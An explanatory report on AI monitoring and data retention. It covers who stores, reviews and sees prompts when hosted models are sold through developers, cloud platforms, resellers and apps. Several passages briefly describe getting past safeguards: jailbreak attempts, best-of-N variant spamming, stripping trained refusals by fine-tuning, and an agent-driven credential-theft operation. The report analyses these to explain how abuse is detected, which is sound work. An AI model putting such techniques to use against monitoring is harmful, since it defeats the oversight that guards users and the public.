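# Who controls a hosted AI model once cloud platforms, resellers and apps deliver it

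## How does a hosted model reach its users?

Hosted access means using an AI model that runs on servers operated by its developer (the company that trained it) or by a cloud company. A person or program sends a request to those servers over the internet, and only the model's answer comes back. The user never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who had the weights and suitable hardware could copy and run the model. Developers sell their strongest models through hosted access. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

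Cost is part of the reason models are hosted. Few organisations have the chips, data and engineers that a large model needs, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Models to Services*, so most would rent one anyway. But developers also present hosting as a means of control, because whoever runs the servers has three powers that a company loses once it publishes the weights. The host can see traffic, meaning the prompts people send, the answers they get and some information about who they are. It can enforce rules, usually a written policy on what customers may do with the model. It can also revoke access for a person, a customer or an entire platform. The developer holds all three powers on its own website, but a cloud company, reseller or app maker takes over some of them on other routes.

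### The argument for keeping the model on a server

Shevlane (2022) named the argument in *Structured Access*, a book chapter that took OpenAI's GPT-3 as its main example. Structured access means letting people use a model at arm's length while withholding what they would need to alter or copy it. Shevlane starts by noting that software is both information and a tool. A developer cannot publish only a safe portion of the information, because users can do nothing with the software if they have too little of it and anything once they have enough.

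Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers they considered often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users got no text unless they found a substitute for that code online. With a substitute, they could get all of the model's output. A developer also cannot take back published weights or stop the first recipients from passing them on.

Shevlane compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can refuse some kinds of request, shut out users who break the rules, change the rules later and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 worked roughly this way, allowing keyword extraction as a safe use, forbidding spam and leaving social media posts to be judged case by case. Outside companies could build apps on GPT-3 if OpenAI approved. Shevlane saw those apps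 as a further safeguard, since a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions has less scope for harm than one that answers anything. In theory, OpenAI could also compare the prompts an app sent with what its maker had promised.

That check works only if the developer knows which apps use its model and receives their prompts. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring app makers to register and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead, according to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026). If a cloud company runs the servers, the developer may never receive the prompts.

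Shevlane raises the objection that this concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling access and little accountability for whom they refuse. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that publishing the weights would not give the public a say either, because each user would gain the freedom to use the technology but no power over how others use it. This reply seems only partly right, because it relies on a wider framework that somebody still has to build. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) adds the practical objection that the developer, despite knowing the model best, often lacks the context to judge whether a particular action is acceptable in a particular business. Both objections rest on the assumption that the developer holds the controls, but whether it does depends on the route by which the model reaches users.

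### Five routes

| Route | Whom the customer contracts with | Who runs the model's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | The developer |
| Direct programming interface | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company, and for some models the developer as well | The cloud company on Amazon Bedrock; the developer on Claude Platform on AWS |
| Intermediary | The intermediary | The developer or a cloud platform, further up the chain |
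| Operator's product | The operator | Whichever supplier the operator has chosen |

Running the servers here means operating the software that computes the answers. The machines themselves may belong to someone else.

The simplest route is the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A person opens an account, accepts the developer's terms and starts typing. Workplace versions can also give the employer some control. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a company's administrators may be able to add, remove and suspend users, and on ChatGPT Enterprise they may also read content and usage logs.

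A direct programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the developer. Each request includes an API key, a secret code the developer uses to identify which account is calling and which to charge. The key identifies only the account, which a thousand people may be using. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its app's users do, and forbid buying or selling keys. Direct API access can still involve another company. For example, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its American and European regional addresses.

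The company that sells a model on a cloud platform may not be the one that runs it. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs the models on its Amazon Bedrock platform. The companies that trained them cannot enter the accounts where they run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Yet AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude as "sold by Anthropic", under Anthropic's own commercial terms, while AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A business that uses Claude on Bedrock has therefore promised Anthropic to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

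Since May 2026, AWS customers have been able to buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS as well as through Bedrock (InfoQ, 2026). Customers of the new service sign in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic operates it, processes the prompts outside AWS and sets the rate limits, which AWS sets on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock to organisations in regulated industries that need certain government security certifications, or that want AWS to be the only company processing their data. Some of the customers with the most sensitive work therefore use Bedrock, where Anthropic sees least. Microsoft and Google run their own platforms, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Agent Platform.

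Shevlane had imagined a central hub that, like Bedrock, would host many developers' models and save smaller laboratories the cost of building their own. But the hub would have an overseeing body to decide who should get which capabilities, whereas Bedrock simply sells access to the models.

Intermediaries pass other people's requests directly to a model. They include resellers; model routers, which choose among several models for each request; and AI gateways, which give a company's software a single entry point to many models. The customer deals with the intermediary, which holds the account with the upstream provider. Zhou and colleagues point out that, without extra technical checks, the customer cannot verify which model is answering. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries to obtain its approval. Approved intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards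 and investigate suspected misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

An operator builds a model into its own product or workplace, for example as a customer service assistant, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's text. OpenAI exempts ordinary apps from the new approval rule, but not from its other rules. The end user, the person using the product, may not know whose model is behind it. Even so, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to the end users of products that contain Claude. The policy requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not to mention Anthropic or Claude.

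These routes also combine. An operator can buy from an intermediary that buys from a cloud platform, and each extra link puts another company between the developer and the end user.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Some safeguards are part of the model. During training, the developer teaches it to refuse certain requests. These refusals are built into the weights, so they work without being switched on, whether users reach the model through a cloud platform, a reseller or an app. Customers can sometimes remove them by training the model further through the developer's customisation service, an attack that Zhou and colleagues include in their survey.

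The other controls operate outside the model. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that scores prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Logs store the text for later checking, and retention is how long a company keeps them. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions for customers it approves. Human reviewers may read what the classifiers flag. Companies can also impose sanctions. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to issue warnings and to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access.

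None of these come with the weights. The company running the service decides whether to add them and in what form. On Bedrock, AWS may run automated detection for breaches of its rules or the developer's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and customers can set whether Bedrock retains their prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Shevlane made a slightly different distinction, between controls in the software and controls in the procedures for getting access, such as vetting users. This groups an output filter with a trained refusal, which is unhelpful for a model that several companies host, because a host can leave the filter out.

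Trained refusals and account monitoring catch different kinds of misuse. A trained refusal depends on the text the model is given, which doesn't show whether the same person asked the other half of the question from another account an hour earlier. Detecting that requires logs and account records, and stopping it requires the power to suspend the user.

### One request, from an employee to the model

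Suppose an employee of a freight company wants to know whether a supplier's contract allows late delivery. The company subscribes to a small software firm's contract-checking app, which uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock. The people and firms in this example are invented, but the cloud arrangements are those AWS and Anthropic describe.

The employee logs in, uploads the contract and types a question. The software firm's server receives the file and the question, the employee's account name and work email, and the network address of the connection, probably that of the freight company's office. The firm also has the freight company's payment details. It is the operator, and it knows more about the employee than any company that handles the request after it.

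Next the app assembles the prompt, starting with its system prompt and perhaps some standard clauses from the firm's library, then adding the contract and the question. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a separate layer, which the app's maker controls. The finished prompt may be many times longer than what the employee typed, and the employee never sees most of it.

The app's server then sends the text to Bedrock with the software firm's AWS credentials. AWS receives all of the text, but the account and the bill are in the software firm's name, and the network address is that of the app's server. AWS has no separate record of the employee unless the app attaches an end-user identifier, a code that distinguishes one user from another without naming them. The contract itself may contain names. If one of the app's five thousand users started asking for help with malware, the requests would arrive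 under the same account as everyone else's. AWS could suspend that account, which would cut off all five thousand users.

The model receives only the text. It gets no payment record or network address, and it gets an account name only if the app has written one into the prompt. The system prompt, the contract and the question reach it as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. If the system prompt describes the user as a lawyer, the model cannot independently check that.

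When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic may receive none of the text. AWS says it processes the data and does not share it with Anthropic, although retention defaults differ by model. A developer can still learn something about customers who use its models through Bedrock. For Mistral's models, AWS may pass on account and usage information to the developer, but not content.

If the software firm moves the app to Claude Platform on AWS, the employee will notice no difference, but Anthropic will now receive the full text. Anthropic will also have the firm's name, country and intended use, which it asks for at sign-up, and can apply its own classifiers and suspend the firm directly. AWS handles the login and the bill. The employee is still one of the software firm's users, and only the firm can easily close that employee's account without affecting the others. If the firm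 had bought its access from a reseller, Anthropic's records would show the reseller's account, and Anthropic might not know that the software firm existed either.

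## Who can read the prompts when a model runs on a cloud platform?

When the freight company's employee sent a contract to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the text reached AWS but not Anthropic. Whether anyone at AWS could open it depended on which Claude model the app used. AWS stores nothing if the app uses Claude Opus 4.8. If the app uses Claude Fable 5, a stronger model that Anthropic released in June 2026, AWS keeps every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and its staff may read some of them. Microsoft and Google have different rules, and Anthropic holds the text on parts of their platforms.

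A company must process a prompt to answer it, but it can do so without keeping a copy. A safety classifier can score the text as it passes through, and only the score needs to be saved. A person can read the prompt later only if somebody stored it, so most of the rules are about how much text a company keeps and who may open it. The companies rewrote several of these rules during 2026, and their pages are not always consistent.

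### Azure OpenAI

Azure OpenAI, part of Microsoft Foundry, sells OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft runs those models itself, with no connection to ChatGPT or OpenAI's own API. As of May 2026, Microsoft promises customers in its data privacy documentation that OpenAI has no access to their prompts or answers. Microsoft must therefore do any checking for misuse itself.

Microsoft's July 2025 documentation on abuse monitoring describes several stages of checking. Classifiers first score each prompt and answer for harmful content and assign a severity level. A second system looks at the customer's behaviour over time, including how often harmful content appears and whether it seems deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to get around the model's refusals, count as a sign of intent. If the content or the pattern seems serious enough, Microsoft may take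 a sample of the text and have another AI model, which keeps no copy, check the system's verdict. Microsoft employees review the text when the AI review's confidence is too low or AI review isn't available.

Microsoft's reviewers can open only text that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. They need a manager's approval and must use secured workstations. For models that run in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are based there too. Microsoft stores the text for human review separately, in the geography the customer chose.

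The privacy documentation gives no time limit for that store. The usual figure of up to 30 days appears in a Microsoft moderator's reply to *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* (Lesson, 2026), a help forum question from a platform that processes property appraisals. The moderator wrote as if Microsoft keeps all prompts for that long, but the documentation describes a store for human review. Neither source makes clear how much unflagged text is stored there.

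Customers who don't want Microsoft to store their prompts, or have no right to allow it, can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. These include customers with highly confidential data. If Microsoft approves, it turns off both the storage and the human review. Automated review can continue as the text passes through, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without people. If the automated system finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the customer's risk of losing access.

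An approved customer can confirm that storage for abuse monitoring is off by looking in its Azure settings for an attribute named ContentLogging with the value "false". The attribute is absent when that storage is on. Approval doesn't affect features that store text by design, such as uploaded files and saved conversation histories.

It is less clear who qualifies. The Microsoft moderator who answered Lesson wrote that there was no public, self-service plan for zero data retention (ZDR), and did not mention modified abuse monitoring. Two days later, a volunteer moderator said modified abuse monitoring was the only route to ZDR and was typically open to customers with a managed enterprise agreement. The volunteer's answer fits Microsoft's documentation better. Under either answer, small customers will probably struggle to get ZDR.

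Under modified abuse monitoring, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has any stored text to review if a pattern of misuse emerges later. The only record would be the customer's own logs, if it keeps any.

### Amazon Bedrock

AWS describes Bedrock's design as "zero operator access", meaning that the people who run the service cannot access customers' prompts and answers. In April 2026, AWS still promised in a help article, without exceptions, that Bedrock stored no prompts and that no human had access to them. By 4 November, AWS had made two kinds of exception to zero operator access. One covers child sexual abuse material in images, where Bedrock may block the request, store the image for review and report it to the authorities. The other kind depends on the model.

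For OpenAI's models other than the open-weight gpt-oss models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, which it holds for up to 30 days and analyses automatically. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. By 23 November AWS had applied the same requirement to Fable 5.2. AWS does not pass the text to OpenAI or Anthropic in any of these cases.

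The rules differ because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to these models. If a classifier misses a harmful request to Fable 5, AWS still has a copy that it can analyse again alongside the customer's other requests. Bedrock's abuse monitoring has no copy of a harmful request to an OpenAI model if the classifier misses it.

Customers control retention through a setting with four ordered modes. Each mode permits everything that the ones above it permit.

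| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS stores nothing |
| default | AWS follows the model's own retention policy, which may include storage for abuse detection |
| aws_review | AWS may also keep text so that its staff can review it |
| provider_data_share | AWS may also share text with the developer, though it no longer does so |

A customer can set the mode for a whole account or for one project within it. Bedrock uses the project's setting if there is one, otherwise the account's, and the model's default if the customer has set neither. The setting applies to one AWS region at a time.

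Each model has its own list of allowed modes, and Bedrock runs the model only if the customer's mode is on the list. The list for Fable 5 contains only aws_review and provider_data_share, so a customer whose mode is none or default gets an error message. The list for Claude Opus 4.8 contains all four modes.

Choosing `aws_review` sets the most that a customer will allow, and AWS may store less. If a model's list includes `none`, AWS stores nothing from that model, whatever the customer has chosen. The software firm with the contract-checking app could therefore set its account to `aws_review`, use Fable 5 for difficult contracts and Opus 4.8 for simple ones, and have AWS keep only the difficult ones. A cautious company can instead forbid its staff to select any mode that allows human review, but then nobody there can use Fable 5 through Bedrock.

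The fourth mode is provider_data_share. When Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, AWS told customers to select this mode, which allowed AWS to pass their text to Anthropic. AWS now calls the mode "legacy" and says it shares no content with developers. Customers who chose it in June can keep it and Fable 5 will still run, but their settings still permit sharing that AWS says it does not do. AWS recommends changing to aws_review.

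AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. The abuse detection page of 4 November limits human review to flagged traffic, while the retention page of 23 November allows AWS to review text from "any request" to a model that requires review. The narrower description is probably closer to what happens, since reviewers could hardly read everything, but a customer who chooses aws_review accepts the broader one.

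Until 31 December 2026, AWS grants zero data retention (ZDR), even on the Fable models, to companies eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). EFS is Anthropic's scheme for keeping monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. For eligible companies, AWS adds `none` to the model's list of allowed modes.

### Claude on Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry offers OpenAI's models and Claude in the same catalogue, but their privacy arrangements are nearly opposite. Microsoft announced in mid-2026 that Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry and is the data processor, a legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Microsoft provides the login, the web address and the bill. Microsoft said in April 2026 that it also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume.

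Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as of 26 November 2026, lists two versions. In the "Hosted on Azure" version, unlike on Bedrock, Anthropic runs its own service on Microsoft's machines. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic stores it on Azure for its own reviewers. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing records go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. The "Hosted on Anthropic" version runs on Anthropic's infrastructure.

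Every version of Fable and Mythos is available only in the form hosted on Anthropic. Mythos is a closely related line of models that only approved partners can use. Both lines are Covered Models, Anthropic's name for models capable enough that it applies extra retention and access rules wherever it sells them. A customer that chose Foundry to keep its data within Azure cannot keep it there when using these models.

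Anthropic can read some of the text from the Azure version, but its account and Microsoft's have differed on whether that text leaves Azure. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation that flagged text could leave the Azure boundary for Anthropic to review. According to Anthropic's November page, the retained text stays on Azure. The rule may have changed in between, or both accounts may be right if Anthropic's reviewers view the text from outside Azure while it remains stored there.

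InfoQ also quoted someone working with a large Dutch bank that bars its staff from using Claude through Foundry. At the time, customers could keep processing within the United States but not within Europe. In November, Anthropic's page still listed only the global and US options.

Where Anthropic is the processor, it does not keep conversations by default, except those with Covered Models, which it keeps for 30 days, according to its *API and data retention* page as of 25 November. But if its systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. The page also applies to Claude Platform on AWS, so a customer who moves there from Bedrock accepts this rule too.

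Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (July 2026) that none of its employees can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Azure customers who already have zero data retention must create a separate Azure subscription for Covered Models so that their other work keeps its existing terms.

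### Google Cloud's Agent Platform

Google sells Claude in two forms, and the customer's choice determines who processes the data. In the "Google managed" form, Google runs the service and is the data processor. Google Cloud advertised this in September 2026 as "in-boundary data processing". In the "Anthropic managed" form, customers sign in and pay through Google, but Anthropic processes their prompts. The model still runs on Google's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, so hardware ownership does not reliably show who can read the prompts.

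In the Google-managed form, monitoring depends on the model. The rules for Google's own Gemini models are fairly light. As of 23 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows Google to log prompts for up to 90 days and have employees read them if classifiers find something suspicious. This applies only to customers on Google's standard online terms. Those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

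One version of Gemini 4 is more permissive about cybersecurity, and Google has a separate rule for it. Google may log all prompts and answers for that version for up to 30 days, but the logs stay inside the customer's environment, and customers with a Master Agreement are again exempt from human review.

The strictest rules cover other companies' models that Google designates as "Advanced AI". These include every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. Newer Claude Opus and Sonnet models count only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* (July 2026), Google logs every prompt and answer, keeps the text outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, and reviews it with automated tools or, where necessary, people. The addendum overrides the customer's earlier choices,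 so a Master Agreement no longer brings an automatic exemption.

For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, but Google by default keeps all traffic to the flagship families, including uploaded files. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as of 29 November, customers can request zero data retention for individual projects. Google passes the request to OpenAI, which decides, so OpenAI has a say over what Google stores even though Google runs the service. Customers that already have OpenAI's approval for its direct API must apply again.

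Google generally stores logs for Advanced AI in the region the customer selected, but it stores logs for OpenAI's flagship models in the United States, in storage that it owns. A European customer relying on the general rule could be wrong about where its logs are.

The more serious conflict is over whether Anthropic sees prompts sent to the Google-managed version of Claude. Google Cloud's set-up instructions for Fable 5 in August included a step to enable sharing with Anthropic, and on 23 November Google Cloud still told customers they must do this to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Yet two days later Anthropic listed Google's platform, alongside Bedrock, as a place where retained data stays within the cloud provider's environment. The addendum that customers sign does not mention passing text to developers.

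Google's text may be out of date, since it lists only the models from June, and AWS dropped a similar requirement that it had at first. Or the statements may describe different things. Google says that both it and the developers run automated tools on the logged data, so Anthropic's tools might analyse text that never leaves Google's cloud. The first explanation seems more likely, but a customer cannot tell from the published pages whether Anthropic has access.

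Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of 24 November, sets a minimum retention period of 30 days on every platform, while AWS and Google promise a maximum of 30 days. Both can be true only if the cloud companies delete the text on exactly the thirtieth day.

Other Claude models may have no such store. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* advises customers to keep at least their last 30 days of logs to investigate possible misuse. Anthropic gives Foundry customers similar advice. Customers who don't follow this advice may have nothing to examine after an incident.

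### A model inside another vendor's product

When an employee uses Claude or GPT inside another company's product, that company also receives the prompt. In GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, GitHub applies its own content filters to the prompt and sends it to whichever company hosts the model. In July 2026, GitHub listed AWS, Anthropic and Google Cloud as hosts for its Claude models, and OpenAI and its own Azure infrastructure for most of its OpenAI models. A programmer who selects Claude Sonnet 5 apparently can't choose which of the three Claude hosts receives the code.

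The companies' agreements with GitHub mainly determine what they may keep. GitHub has zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, although the Anthropic agreement doesn't cover some preview features. The programmer's employer has no part in these negotiations. The user's subscription can also change who processes the code. GitHub's suggestions as a programmer types come from models on Azure for business plans and from the hosting company Fireworks AI for free and student plans.

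Fable is an exception to the usual arrangement. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it announced that Anthropic would retain prompts and answers, as it already did for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 is off for business and enterprise customers until an administrator enables it, which counts as acknowledging the retention. Eligible enterprises can use both models with zero data retention (ZDR) until the end of 2026.

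GitHub's description does not match how AWS treats Fable on Bedrock, where AWS keeps the text and Anthropic receives none of it. Presumably GitHub sends Fable requests to a service that Anthropic runs. If so, when a company uses Fable 5.1 both directly on Bedrock and through Copilot, AWS holds the Bedrock prompts and Anthropic holds the Copilot prompts.

Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, whose weights Moonshot AI has published. GitHub and Microsoft run the model on American servers and send no data to Moonshot, so Moonshot has none of the users' prompts, unlike Anthropic, which keeps prompts sent to Fable.

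In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, Microsoft and Anthropic have the reverse of their roles on Foundry. Since January 2026, Anthropic has been Microsoft's subprocessor for Copilot, meaning it handles customers' text on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft previously required customers who wanted Claude in Copilot to accept Anthropic's separate terms. A company might therefore use Claude under Anthropic's contract when it builds an app on Foundry, and under Microsoft's when its staff use Copilot.

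Microsoft enables Claude by default for most commercial customers, but not in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries or the United Kingdom, because Claude falls outside Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within the EU. Copilot inside individual apps such as PowerPoint has a separate setting for Claude. As of June 2026, that setting was on by default for European and British customers whose accounts were created after 25 March 2026. An administrator who checks only the general setting could wrongly conclude that no text goes to Anthropic.

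Some preview models come from what Microsoft calls independent processors, whose own terms may require them to keep customers' data.

The person most likely to read an employee's prompt is often a coworker. As of March 2026, Microsoft let a customer's administrators search stored Copilot conversations and export the ones from Teams, its chat software. Employees can delete their own Copilot history.

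### The platforms compared

The dates are those of the companies' documentation.

| Platform and model | Date | Who stores the text | Who reviews it | Does the developer see it? | Who may opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | July 2025 to May 2026 | Microsoft, up to 30 days | AI first, then Microsoft staff | No | Customers Microsoft approves for modified abuse monitoring |
| Bedrock: OpenAI models, except gpt-oss | 4 Nov 2026 | AWS, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Automated systems | No | Eligible customers, through AWS |
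| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 4 and 23 Nov 2026 | AWS, all traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems, then AWS staff. AWS's pages differ on whether staff may read unflagged text | No | Customers eligible for EFS, until 31 Dec 2026 |
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 Nov 2026 | Nobody | No human review | No | Not needed |
| Foundry: Claude Fable and Mythos | 24 to 26 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, all traffic for 30 days; flagged text up to two years | Automated systems, then Anthropic staff | Yes | Customers Anthropic authorises, except for flagged text |
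| Foundry: other Claude models | July and 25 to 26 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, flagged text, up to two years. Accounts differ on whether it can leave Azure | Anthropic | Yes, if flagged | ZDR is available but does not cover flagged text |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | 23 Nov 2026 | Google, suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Automated systems, then Google staff | Google is the developer | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default |
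| Google Cloud: OpenAI flagship models | 23 and 29 Nov 2026 | Google, all traffic, up to 30 days. Google's pages differ on the region | Automated systems, then Google staff | Unclear: Google says developers' tools analyse the logs | Projects OpenAI approves |
| Google Cloud, Google managed: Claude Fable and Mythos | 30 July and 23 to 25 Nov 2026 | Google, all traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems, then Google staff | In dispute: Google requires sharing for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic says the data stays with Google | Projects Anthropic approves |
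| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed, and Claude Platform on AWS | 25 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, all Covered Model traffic for 30 days; flagged text up to two years | Automated systems, then Anthropic staff | Yes | ZDR on request; Covered Models need Anthropic's express approval. Neither covers flagged text |
| GitHub Copilot: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 1 Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifiers | Yes | Eligible enterprises, until the end of 2026 |
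| Microsoft 365 Copilot: Claude, except some preview models | March and June 2026 | Microsoft, as Copilot history | The customer's administrators can search it | Anthropic processes it for Microsoft | Administrators can switch Claude off |

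## Does catching misuse require keeping customers' data?

Before June 2026, a company with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could use Claude without anyone routinely storing its prompts. Anthropic ended this for its strongest models on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Most of the 30-day rules for Claude in the table above date from that decision. Anthropic then spent much of the year working out with its customers who should store the text.

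### The June rule

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it more widely. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set a 30-day retention period for both, on every platform that offered them. Ordinary users of the Claude app noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude directly or through a cloud platform. They could turn retention on or stay with older models.

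Anthropic applied the rule to a category, Covered Models, so that it would carry over to later releases. A Covered Model has abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, that are a substantial step up from earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. By late November, Anthropic's list of Covered Models consisted of versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic decides which models belong on the list, and the published definition contains no score or threshold that an outsider could check.

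The wording also loosened after the launch. In June, Anthropic's reviewers could open a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Anthropic would keep text beyond 30 days only for a safety investigation or a legal duty. The later version lists flagged content as one example of what reviewers may open, and Anthropic may keep text longer simply because it was flagged.

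On Amazon Bedrock, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. AWS warned in a blog post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. That week, Anthropic's own page contradicted this by describing retained Bedrock data as staying in the customer's AWS environment.

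The models were available for only three days before Anthropic asked AWS on 12 June to withdraw them from all users, citing a US government export control directive. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged, according to Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

### What a single request can't show

A classifier that checks each request separately, without storing it, can catch requests that are harmful on their face. Anthropic argues for retaining data because the most serious misuse often isn't apparent from a single request. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, where someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Hundreds of similar prompts from the same account are hard to explain innocently, even though a defender could learn very little from any one refused prompt.

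Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen credentials as another example. A thief who uses a bank's account looks like the bank, and the clearest sign may be a change in how the account is used. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites this operation as a case that request-by-request screening handles badly.

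Anthropic chose these examples, and they don't show how much stored text it needed to find the culprits. But OpenAI accepts the same premise, despite having a commercial reason not to. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) was written to reassure customers that zero data retention (ZDR) would continue, yet it concedes that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and that OpenAI's existing checks under ZDR examine each interaction separately.

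Suppose someone misusing a model sends sixty requests, and a classifier has a 5% chance of flagging each one, independently of the rest. Single flags are often mistakes, so the monitoring system raises an alert only after three. An observer who sees all sixty requests can expect three flags on average, and gets an alert about 58% of the time. If three observers see twenty requests each and don't share their flags, each can expect only one flag on average. Each then has about a 7.5% chance of getting an alert, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 21%.

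The separate observers could compensate by raising the alarm after two flags. That would restore their chance of catching the misuse but also lead them to accuse more innocent people. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests.

| Who sees the sixty requests | Flags needed for an alert | Chance of an alert about the misuser | Chance of an alert about an ordinary user |
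|---|---|---|---|
| One observer sees all of them | 3 | 58% | 2.2% |
| Three observers see twenty each | 3 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Three observers see twenty each | 2 | 60% | 5.0% |

With 100,000 ordinary users sending sixty requests each, one observer would raise about 2,200 false alarms, and three observers with the lower threshold would raise about 5,000, at nearly the same detection rate. Somebody has to look into each false alarm. The percentages are invented, and real flags are not independent, since a classifier that misses one version of a request will probably miss a close rewording. The example illustrates why pooling helps but doesn't estimate how much.

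However, the observer in this example needs very little data. It has to keep a count of each user's flags, but it can delete the text. It also has to link requests from the same person, and stored prompts may not reveal that link if the person has three accounts.

Counting flagged requests does not catch misuse when each request is harmless on its own, because the classifier flags none of them. To find the pattern, a system must compare what the requests were about, so it needs their text or a good summary of it. A developer that learns of a new misuse technique also needs the text of earlier requests to check whether anyone has already used it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot recognise behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

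Anthropic seems right that somebody must keep a record, and that for the hardest cases the record must include the text. Its argument supports the arrangement it imposed in June much less strongly. In its September announcement, Anthropic asks for storage over "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't explain why that should be 30 days. Its reasoning also doesn't require the developer to hold the text.

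### The customers' case

The objections in June were mostly about a new company seeing the data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the firm Securosis, argued that customers valued Bedrock as a neutral place between themselves and the model developers. Farris wrote that if Anthropic received the prompts, Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad. A German Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said the requirement would be a deal breaker.

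Health data posed a contractual obstacle. American health privacy law requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient records on its behalf. Customers with such an agreement with AWS might now need one with Anthropic, and it was unclear whether Anthropic offered one for data arriving through Bedrock.

Rules often govern who may see a law firm's privileged material or a drug company's safety reports. Several companies that Anthropic later consulted said that any human reviewer had to be one of their own people, already trained and cleared. Adding a vendor that stores data is also slow, because a company may have to notify all its customers and amend its contracts.

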